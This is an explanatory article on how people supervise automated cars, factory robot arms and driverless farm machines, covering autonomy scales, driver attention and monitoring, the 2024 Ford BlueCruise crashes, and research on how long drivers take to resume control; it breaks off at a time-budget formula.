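# Human supervision of automated cars, factory robots and farm machines

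## How the human role changes as robots do more of the work

Human supervision of automated machines is the work left to people when a machine does most of a task: watching it, correcting it, taking control from it, or walking out to free it when it gets stuck. This work varies greatly between settings, as an ordinary morning for three people shows.

A driver in slow motorway traffic watches a film while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. When the queue clears, a chime sounds and the driver has several seconds to look up, understand the road situation and take the wheel. In a factory, an assembler presses cables into a housing that a robot arm holds at chest height. Every half minute, the arm turns the housing and the assembler starts on the next side. A farmer two kilometres from the field gets a phone message that a tractor cultivating by itself has stopped. The camera shows a branch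 across its path, and the farmer must decide whether to send the tractor round it or drive out with a saw.

### Three arrangements and two roles

The driver and the car work under hybrid control, in which control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. The chime is a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume driving, and the takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate control input. The assembler does collaborative work, in which person and robot share a space and a task but each keeps to its own part of it. This avoids the risk of a failed handover, but the assembler works within reach of a moving arm. The farmer does one-to-many supervision, in which one person oversees several machines at once. The farmer gains little from supervising a single tractor; the saving in labour comes with the third or fourth machine. Some growers already work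 this way. One person can remotely supervise several GUSS orchard sprayers, according to a late 2022 market review in the trade magazine Farm Equipment.

No supervision arrangement is tied to a particular industry. *Human-robot collaboration in agricultural robots* (2019) recommends that farms pair a person with a semi-autonomous robot, because fields were too changeable for the robots of that time to manage alone. A company whose staff remotely help a fleet of driverless taxis is using one-to-many supervision.

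In these arrangements, a person can be an operator or a supervisor. An operator directly controls a machine's movements, on board or remotely. Remote operation is called teleoperation. A supervisor monitors one or more machines working by themselves and steps in when necessary. Either role can be done nearby or from a distance, and one person can switch between them within a minute. If the farmer uses the phone's on-screen joystick to steer the tractor around the branch, the farmer is an operator until the tractor is clear, then a supervisor again. The assembler becomes an operator when they take hold of the arm to guide it.

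A supervisor's work begins before the machine moves. For the driverless Case IH Trident applicator, which spreads material on fields, Farm Equipment says someone must first define the mission, map the field boundaries and create a path plan. The supervisor then monitors the machine, makes adjustments and occasionally intervenes, which means taking any action required because the machine cannot or should not continue by itself. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs of this kind as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". That description fits a farmer supervising one reliable tractor, but it fits less well when there are ten tractors and the ground is wet.

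Brochures and research papers often use the word "operator" for both roles, and laws on farm robots define the supervisor in their own terms.

### Ten ways to divide a decision

Engineers usually describe how far a machine works by itself with a numbered scale, and several scales are in use. An early and influential one comes from robots that work under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In paraphrase:

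1. The person does the whole job up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
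7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own criteria call for a report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and reports only if its own criteria call for a report.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to anyone setting up supervision, because it changes what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the tractor's software finds a way round the branch, a level 5 tractor waits until the farmer taps "approve", while a level 6 tractor sets off after a delay unless the farmer objects. If the farmer's phone is in another room, the farmer loses an hour of cultivation at level 5, while at level 6 the tractor takes a route that nobody has looked at. Which outcome is worse depends on what is beside the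 branch.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) observes that the scale's wording is neutral enough to apply beyond work at sea. The scale covers who chooses, who can refuse and how much the person is told. It doesn't specify where the person must be or how long "plenty of time" is.

It also gives one number to a whole task, though most tasks have several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The farmer's tractor is highly automated in the first function (cameras and satellite positioning) and the last (steering and the implement), but less so in the middle two. Its software can detect an obstacle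 and stop, but the farmer identifies the obstacle as a branch and decides how to deal with it. The factory arm automatically follows a sequence that an engineer fixed months earlier, while the assembler judges whether the cable has seated properly. In the car, all four functions are automatic until the chime, when they all return to the driver at nearly the same time.

This is more useful than a single number for working out what a person will be doing. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it. The farmer with the driverless tractor no longer steers but now has to interpret camera pictures, which was unnecessary when the farmer sat in the cab and could see the branch through the windscreen.

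### The driving levels

The best-known levels of driving automation, 0 to 5, come from *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which the standards body ISO and the engineers' association SAE International issued jointly in August 2021. SAE publishes a technically identical version as J3016. The standard sorts systems by who performs the driving task and who responds when the system can no longer perform it.

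At Level 0 the person drives. At Level 1 a system takes over either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it takes over both, but the driver still does the rest and supervises the system throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task, including watching the road. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operating conditions (its "operational design domain"), which are the places, speeds, weather and tasks its engineers designed it for. One of the standard's examples is a Level 3 feature for dense traffic on controlled-access motorways. When the traffic thins out, the car leaves its operating conditions even though nothing has broken. Level 5 removes these limits.

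Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who brings the car to a safe state. A machine that cannot continue is in a safe state when it poses no unacceptable risk, which usually means it is standing still. The standard's nearest term is "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without human help. It might pull onto the shoulder and switch on the hazard lights or, after a worse failure, stop in its own path. A Level 3 system may be able to do this where the shoulder is clear, but its maker cannot guarantee it everywhere, so a person has to be ready to take over.

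The standard calls that person a "fallback-ready user". The person is not operating the car and need not monitor the road, but must be able to do both at short notice. After a takeover request, the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds"; the standard gives no more exact figure. In one of its examples, a radar sensor fails, the system issues the request, and the car slows down while the person gets ready. In another, a tyre bursts and the person is expected to respond to the feel of the car, so even someone who is allowed to watch a film must notice more than the system's alerts.

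Under the standard, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next. The feature's design also determines the human role, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that keeps a distance to the car ahead) is still the driver. The level therefore describes a person's duty but does not show whether people fulfil it.

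The 2021 edition of the taxonomy is still current. It entered the official stage "to be revised" in June 2023, and ISO/SAE started a revision project that August, but the new edition is not out. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), a standard for Level 3 motorway driving, has the existing taxonomy among its related standards. Anyone who writes a level into a contract or safety case would do well to name the edition.

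The standard under revision describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories without ranking them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people read them as a ranking anyway. Some manufacturers advertise "L2+", which suggests something close to Level 3, although the driver must still supervise throughout. The paper also cites a survey from before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car. Owner's manuals may not clear up the confusion, since the Level 2 manuals that the researchers examined, from makers including Tesla, Ford and BMW, use brand names for the systems and don't mention the levels.

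Their main criticism is that a single number mixes what the system can do with what the person must do, and they would describe the two separately. Their evidence is thin (one workshop with seven experts, plus a reading of manuals and media), but the criticism does not depend on it, because anyone can check the criticism against the definitions.

### The field-robot levels

Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell built a scale that ranks farm robots by how long they typically work between human interventions. A No-Till Farmer magazine article describes the levels, and *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, a presentation by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, covers them more briefly. The table lists them beside the driving levels.

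| Level | Car | Field robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person drives | The person steers by teleoperation |
| 1 | The system controls steering or speed; the driver does the rest and supervises | The person stays within sight of the robot; about 5 minutes between interventions |
| 2 | The system controls steering and speed; the driver supervises | The person stays on site or nearby; about 1 hour |
| 3 | The system drives within its operating conditions; a person takes over on request | One person oversees many robots; up to 8 hours |
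| 4 | As Level 3, but the system reaches a safe state unaided | The supervisor can be off site; up to 3 days |
| 5 | As Level 4, without limits on the operating conditions | The robots improve from their own experience; more than 3 days |

The person changes from operator to supervisor at level 2. At level 1, which the magazine illustrates with a satellite-guided tractor, someone follows the robot through the field. At level 2, that person can do other work nearby but will probably supervise only one or two robots. Large deployments start to make sense at level 3, although someone may still have to be in the field to swap batteries, make repairs or rescue a stranded machine. Level 4 requires better software, base stations where robots change their own batteries, and a reliable connection to people elsewhere.

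The times are round design targets, not measurements, and they sometimes conflict with the text around them. No-Till Farmer describes a level 3 team as able to deal with unusual situations for several days, yet gives eight hours as the longest gap between interventions. Perhaps batteries and repairs account for the difference. Chowdhary and Soman also founded EarthSense, a field-robot company, so they have a commercial interest in how buyers rate such machines. Time between interventions is still a useful measure because a farmer can test it with a notebook and a watch, which isn't true of most definitions of autonomy. The record should also include the operating conditions, since a robot that runs for eight hours between clean, straight rows may last twenty minutes among weeds.

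### Why "level 3" means different work in a car and in a field

The person in a Level 3 car must sit in the driver's seat, stay awake and be ready to drive within seconds, but the person in charge of a level 3 field robot may be doing another job, such as mending a fence. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues label their level 3 "mind off", which no carmaker could responsibly offer in a Level 3 car.

The difference arises because the driving levels don't specify how often a person must intervene, and the field-robot levels don't specify how quickly. In stop-and-go traffic that keeps clearing, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature might issue a takeover request every few minutes, more often than a level 1 field robot needs help. When a field robot averages eight hours between interventions, the person might have two seconds to respond or the whole afternoon. It is usually closer to the afternoon, because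 a slow machine that stops in an empty field is already in a safe state or close to one, whereas a car at motorway speed has to get through traffic to reach one.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* warns that levels from one environment may not map clearly onto another. Scales differ even within farming. In the five-level list that Farm Equipment describes as generally accepted in the industry, the person at level 3 has hands and eyes off but "mind on". One expert in Power & Motion's *The 5 Levels of Autonomy in Off-Highway Equipment* expects most industries to stay around a Level 4 at which an operator or supervisor is still in the field, whereas on the researchers' scale level 4 is where the supervisor can first leave.

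This confusion gives sellers some freedom in the level they claim. Craig Rupp, founder of the tractor-automation company Sabanto, told Farm Equipment that his tractors had run for 48 hours without stopping in 480-acre fields, with nobody watching from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. When asked when Level 5 would come to farming, he said his company was already doing it. The industry's list defines Level 5 as a machine that can go anywhere and do anything an experienced human can, and cultivating and planting in prepared fields falls well short of that. On the researchers' scale, nine hours without an intervention would put the tractors just past level 3. The overnight run is still impressive, and its length is more useful to a buyer than the Level 5 label.

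### Four questions for any arrangement

A description of the human role that works for cars, factories and farms has to start from the person's duties rather than numbered levels of automation. Most of those duties can be described by how often the machine needs a person, how quickly the person must respond, where the person can respond from, and how many machines the person is responsible for at once.

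Research on farm costs points to much the same list. *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* finds that the amount of supervision worth paying for depends on the number of interventions, the supervisor's location and the number of robots. It leaves out speed of response, presumably because a crop robot that waits mostly just delays its owner's work, but a list for cars must include it.

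Here are the answers for the three people described at the start, assuming the farmer has four tractors at level 3 of the researchers' scale.

| | Driver in a Level 3 car | Assembler beside a robot arm | Farmer with four tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Whenever the car leaves its operating conditions or something fails; possibly several times in one trip | In every work cycle, here each half minute | Once in eight hours for each tractor, so about every two hours |
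| How quickly? | Within seconds | At the pace of the task; protection from the moving arm cannot depend on the assembler's reactions | Within minutes or hours, provided the tractor has stopped in a safe state |
| From where? | The driver's seat | Within reach of the arm | Anywhere with a connection for decisions; the field itself for branches, batteries and repairs |
| For how many? | One car | Usually one arm | Four tractors |

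The answers depend on one another. The rate of calls is the number of robots multiplied by how often each needs help. Ten robots that each need help once every eight hours produce a call every 48 minutes on average, and ten that each need it hourly produce one every six minutes. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, also depends on how long each call takes. Response time and location constrain each other too, since a farmer who must reach a machine within ten minutes cannot live twenty minutes away.

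Poor mobile coverage can also affect how quickly a farmer must respond and whether they receive an alert. Many fields have no coverage, but an industry interviewee in DTN Progressive Farmer's *Build Trust in Tech Before Autonomy* (2022) explains that a machine can download its job beforehand and work without a signal. When something unexpected happens, a machine at a low level of autonomy relies on a person to decide what to do, while one at a higher level adjusts and finishes the job. A low-level machine that stops where there is no signal therefore waits until someone notices. If it is in the middle of a field, the farmer can lose a morning's work. If it is halfway across a farm road, the farmer has much less time to respond, closer to what a car's driver has, but gets no alert.

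## Keeping a driver attentive while the car drives

While a Level 2 car steers and brakes, the driver must supervise it by watching the road and may have to take over at any moment. Often there is no warning, because a system that has not detected a stopped lorry cannot warn the driver about it. The driver then has a few seconds to respond, perhaps after an hour in which nothing needed correcting.

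### Why a reliable car is hard to watch

Researchers call a person in this position "out of the loop", because the machine senses, decides and acts without them. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four resulting problems. Vigilance declines, so the longer people watch for a rare event, the more likely they are to miss it. They come to over-trust the machine, especially when it is reliable. They lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They also lose practice, so they are clumsier when they have to take control.

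On a motorway, these problems make each other worse. A driver whose car has kept its lane faultlessly for three weeks starts reading messages at the wheel. The driver looks up and sees brake lights close ahead, but doesn't know whether the next lane is free and hasn't braked hard for months.

Automation can also hide a fault as it grows. Kaber and Endsley recount a near-crash in which a Boeing 747's autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot noticed nothing until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before recovering. A car that steers to correct for a soft tyre could hide the problem from its driver in the same way.

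### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had argued earlier that such problems are inherent in the job. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. It starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. Whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate stays with a person, who usually has to check that the automatic system works and take over when it doesn't.

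Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. It is also odd to ask a person to judge whether the automatic system is doing its job well, when the designer installed it because it does that job better than a person.

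Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, and takeovers tend to come when something has already gone wrong and a person needs more skill than usual. It also takes time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that plant workers may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

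She also worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The same worry applies to cars. A forty-year-old with a new Level 2 car can draw on two decades of steering and braking, but someone who learns to drive in one won't have that experience.

Her final irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She suggested regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators and automatic systems whose failures are obvious. She advised against adding artificial failures to keep people alert, because people would stop trusting the system. She thought only a reliable automatic response would be enough for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable,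 then in her view they should not build the plant.

Half an hour is not necessarily the limit for motorway driving, because traffic changes far more than the displays in those vigilance experiments. Her point about fast failures applies more strongly to cars, because a driver closing on a stationary vehicle never has the minutes to think that an engineer in a control room often has.

### What experiments show about failures

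Kaber and Endsley tested whether people do better when they keep doing part of the work. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the task between student and computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, control returned to the student three times, for a minute each. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening.

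Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They missed the most boxes when they had no help, so it is not clear that switching the automation off would solve the problem of being out of the loop.

In an earlier experiment, participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions, until it broke down. People with poorer situation awareness then took longer to decide what to do next. Both situation awareness and performance after the breakdown had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the level of automation. A correlation of −1 would mean that they always got worse as automation increased. The correlation for workload was zero, so with more automation people lost track of the situation without finding the work any easier.

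A 2014 analysis combined 18 such experiments, including the navigation one. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of +0.51) and with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), but less consistently. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

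The trade-off was stronger in six experiments where automation went from informing people to choosing actions for them. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. This is the most relevant result for drivers, because a lane-departure warning only informs them, whereas a Level 2 system chooses when to steer and brake. But the −0.90 is weak evidence, because it appears to come from only two experiments. The other four have no result for a return to manual work.

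A carmaker also cannot use any of these correlations to predict how late a driver will brake, because most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks and a ranking shows only the direction of an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, even doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Still, the experiments show that a person can perform worse after a failure because the automation worked well beforehand, and there is no obvious reason why this would not apply to drivers.

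### What drivers do with the system on

There is more direct evidence about where drivers look. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare Level 2 with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. With the system on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things. The shift was 0.51 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and they found no sign that selective publication had inflated it.

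Mental workload was about the same in Level 2 as in manual driving, contrary to the common idea that Level 2 gives the driver a rest. Supervising the car seems to replace the effort of driving it with another kind of effort.

The evidence on phones and other side activities is more mixed. Drivers did somewhat more of these with the system on (0.28), but the result came largely from three simulator samples with a large increase (0.76). On real roads, the increase was 0.11 and not statistically significant. That is encouraging for carmakers, but Vasta and Biondi warn that experimenters rode along in nearly all the studies, and people may behave better with someone else in the car.

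Experience with the system may make attention worse. In two of the road studies, drivers already familiar with Level 2 systems gave more of their attention to other tasks when the system was on, which is consistent with over-trust growing with use. Attention may also decline during a drive. In one simulator study, glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of the drive with Level 2, but not with manual driving. Findings are mixed on whether reaction times slow over a drive.

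### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a driver on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The car hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, covered this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*.

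The car's monitoring camera recorded where the driver was looking. The times below come from Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, which reports the NTSB's evidence. The distances are based on an assumed steady speed of 74 mph (119 km/h).

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Last 30 seconds | From about 990 m | The car gave two alerts, each with a sound and a visual message |
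| Last 5 seconds | From 165 m | The driver looked mostly at the central screen |
| 3.6 seconds | 119 m | The driver glanced at the road for a fraction of a second |
| 2 seconds | 66 m | A camera image showed the driver upright and facing forward |
| 1.6 seconds | 53 m | The driver glanced at the road again |
| Impact | 0 m | The car struck the Honda at nearly 74 mph; the driver had not braked |

At the 3.6-second glance, the driver could perhaps still have stopped. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 118 metres to stop from that speed. By the last glance it was too late, because the Honda was 53 metres away and braking alone takes about 68.

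The driver told police he had been using the navigation system to find a charging station. The NTSB attributed the crash to this distraction and to his over-reliance on BlueCruise. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* lists two technical failures among the contributing causes: BlueCruise did not detect the Honda, and the separate automatic emergency braking did not respond to it.

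The Philadelphia crash followed eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. A Ford using BlueCruise was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. The driver was drunk and distracted by her phone, and again neither the driver nor the car braked.

*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the investigators also found that the driver monitoring missed glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Both statements can be true, because a Level 2 system relies on the driver to see a stationary car and may work as designed even when it fails to detect one.

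### How the car monitors its driver

The older monitoring method uses a sensor in the steering system to measure torque, the slight twist that a resting hand puts on the wheel. The car gives a warning if the sensor detects none for a while. This method is cheap, but it cannot show where the driver is looking. A light grip may not register, and a weight hung from the rim can imitate a hand. The method also does not work for hands-free systems.

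Gaze tracking uses a camera pointed at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so it works at night. Software locates the head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking and measures how long the driver looks away from the road. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines several cameras to judge whether a driver is ready to take over a Level 3 car. Head position alone is a poor guide to attention, as the San Antonio image of a driver sitting upright and facing forward shows. A camera also covers only part of the cabin, and in Philadelphia the phone the driver may have been looking at was outside its view.

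When the software detects signs that the driver has stopped watching, the warnings escalate. They typically start with a message on the dashboard, followed by a chime and then perhaps a tug of the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car may slow down and stop with its hazard lights on. Some systems also have a lockout. Drivers who ignore several warnings can't use the system for the rest of the trip, which gives them a reason to take warnings seriously. The lockout shouldn't take effect while the driver is still looking away, because nobody would be steering.

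How well a camera system detects distraction depends a lot on how its software times glances away from the road. Vasta and Biondi cite US guidance on in-car displays that treats a single glance of more than two seconds as a sign of distraction. The San Antonio car was travelling fast enough to cover 66 metres in that time. A system that gave a warning after every such glance would annoy drivers who were checking a mirror or their speed, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. A system that waits longer misses short lapses. If it also restarts its count whenever the driver's eyes return to the road, a driver who glances up often enough can spend most of a minute looking at the screen without triggering a warning.

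In Europe and other places that apply UN Regulation 171, a Level 2 system can be approved only if it monitors the driver. The regulation took effect in September 2024, and its term for these systems is "driver control assistance systems". The car must monitor the driver's physical and visual engagement, warn a disengaged driver with increasing urgency, and come to a safe stop if the driver remains unresponsive. It must also be able to withhold the system for the rest of the trip from a driver who repeatedly or persistently disengages.

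*Driver-Net* describes a separate EU rule that requires every new vehicle made since 7 July 2024 to have a drowsiness and attention warning. The rule also covers cars without a Level 2 system.

The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB called for stronger federal performance standards for partial automation, better detection of distraction, and changes to BlueCruise that would reduce speeding and improve driver attention.

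### Whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive

The evidence that drivers look away is much stronger than the evidence that monitoring stops them. Vasta and Biondi left out studies of new interventions, so their results do not show how much attention stricter camera monitoring or an earlier warning would restore. The Ford crashes show that a monitored driver can ignore two alerts, but not how often alerts work, because crash reports don't include drivers who look up in time to avoid a crash.

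Some of the failures may come from treating all drivers alike. *Human Centered Non Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) points out that existing monitoring often uses one model of attentiveness for everyone, though people's bodies and behaviour vary a good deal. The study tested a personalised approach in a Level 2 car on public highways. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, also describes attention during a drive as varying greatly between drivers. Personalised models might detect a tired or distracted driver sooner. Detection isn't enough, though, since in San Antonio the car detected that something was wrong and the driver still didn't act.

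A convincing test would assign drivers at random to stricter or laxer monitoring, follow them for months without an experimenter in the car, and measure how quickly they notice real hazards. Measuring gaze alone would not be enough, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Whether Level 2 is still safer than driving by hand

Defenders of Level 2 can accept all of this and still argue that it saves lives. People also read messages, drink and fall asleep in ordinary cars, which do not keep themselves in their lane while this happens. The drunk driver in Philadelphia might well have crashed without BlueCruise, perhaps sooner. On this view, Level 2 only has to make imperfect drivers safer than they would be in an ordinary car.

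That is a reasonable argument, and only crash rates can settle it, but the public figures are mostly counts. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has opened 46 special investigations in a decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. A separate inquiry covers 3.2 million Teslas and began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. These figures show that the failures are real, but we can't calculate a crash rate from them without the distance driven, and NHTSA chooses which crashes to investigate.

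Even crash rates can mislead if they come from different kinds of road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual driving causes one crash per million miles on motorways and four in towns, and that people drive equally far on each. The manual average is then 2.5. A Level 2 system used only on motorways, with 1.5 crashes per million miles, would look 40% safer than manual driving, even though its crash rate is 50% higher than that of manual driving on motorways.

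It can also be hard to establish whether the person or the software was driving. Condon reports that a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Investigators could correct his account, but no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash, as Skores notes, so other crashes may be wrongly attributed to the driver or the software.

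The claim that monitored Level 2 driving is safer therefore remains plausible but unproved. A company that runs a fleet can get slightly better evidence about its own drivers if its cars have attention warnings that also work in manual driving. It can compare warnings per hour with the Level 2 system on and off, on the same roads and at similar times of day. Warnings are far more common than crashes, so a difference should show up within months.

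## Handing control back to a driver

The driver of a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road, a job that Level 2 drivers often do badly, but must still take over when the car signals. Safety therefore depends heavily on what happens in the seconds after the signal.

### From the request to stable control

A takeover begins when the system detects that it is close to a limit. Many countries approve Level 3 motorway systems under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which distinguishes planned events, such as reaching the driver's exit, from unplanned events, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a lorry. A map can give the car minutes of notice before an exit. The car may detect a fallen load only a few hundred metres ahead, and a sensor can fail without notice.

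The car then issues the takeover request, usually a sound and a dashboard message, and the driver looks up from the film, though not necessarily at the road. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied 30 people on public roads in a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person drives a car that seems to drive itself. When the request came, participants looked away from the road ahead and towards the instrument cluster. A dashboard message may well draw the eyes there.

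Next, the driver has to work out why the car is asking them to take over, what is alongside it and whether to brake or change lanes. While doing this, they move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, so they can be holding the wheel before they know what is ahead.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, counts takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually set this at 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. The review cites evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between scenarios, so this time is a poor guide to how difficult a takeover is.

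After the first input, the driver may go on braking or steering for several seconds before the car is stable in its lane at a suitable speed. Studies divide this sequence in different ways. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) measures "reaction time" to the first movement of the wheel or brake, and "takeover time" to 2 degrees of steering. It judges quality by the strongest acceleration in any direction after the takeover. Anyone comparing two suppliers' takeover times needs to know what each supplier measured.

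### How long drivers take

A typical takeover takes two or three seconds, but some take far longer. Liang and colleagues' review draws on an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Since each mean covers several drivers, some individuals must have been slower still. A time budget based on the average will therefore be too short for many people.

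Reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars give shorter times, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers already watching the road, so the figures are a poor guide to how quickly somebody watching a film would take over.

The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including traffic, weather, and the driver's fatigue and experience. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.18 seconds in light traffic. The evidence on age is inconsistent. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger drivers, but another study found no significant difference. The form of the request can also matter. People on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal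 alone and 2.15 when the car added vibration.

These experiments differ in their drivers, roads and tasks, so they can't show which factor matters most. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in use, but no generally accepted standard.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

A driver who is short of time may take over quickly and overreact. In one of the reviewed experiments, drivers took over in an average of 2.10 seconds when given 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when given 7, but the researchers recommended allowing at least 7 seconds.

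Takeover quality therefore needs its own measures. Common ones are the hardest braking, the largest steering angle and the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the number of seconds before the car would hit something if nothing changed speed, and the minimum is the lowest value reached during the takeover. These measures can conflict, because a driver who brakes violently may keep a comfortable time to collision with the obstacle ahead but alarm the lorry driver behind.

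*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested what predicts how quickly and how well drivers take over. In a simulator in Delft, 57 drivers each did nine takeovers on a motorway at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic density and a memory task at three levels of difficulty. Each request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene in its lane. After exclusions, 466 takeovers remained.

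The researchers measured situation awareness with questionnaires and eye-tracking glasses. They also measured "spare capacity", the difference between what drivers feel able to do and what the task demands of them. A machine-learning model first predicted each aspect of the takeover from the driver's age, experience and driving style alone. The table shows how much its error fell when the researchers added either measure.

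| What the model predicted | Error reduction from situation awareness | Error reduction from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual driving | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Largest steering angle | 3.4% (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Hardest braking | 2.6% (not significant) | 13.1% |

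Drivers who were more aware of the situation reacted sooner, but spare capacity better predicted how smoothly they then drove. Neither measure improved predictions of the minimum time to collision.

I would be cautious about designing a car around the spare-capacity result. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so a person who had just braked hard may have rated the task as difficult for that reason. A car would have to estimate spare capacity before it asked the driver to take over.

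Some evidence about the quality of takeovers comes from real roads, though it covers Level 2 cars, whose drivers often take over without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. In 2,031 of the cases analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

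This shows that the moment of switching is too early to call a takeover successful. It doesn't prove that the takeovers caused the danger, because a car closing on another will keep getting nearer until somebody brakes. Unlike Level 3 drivers, these drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

### How long a time budget should be

The time budget has to cover the takeover time and leave enough time to deal with the hazard. Liang and colleagues' review calls the second part the takeover buffer:

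Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

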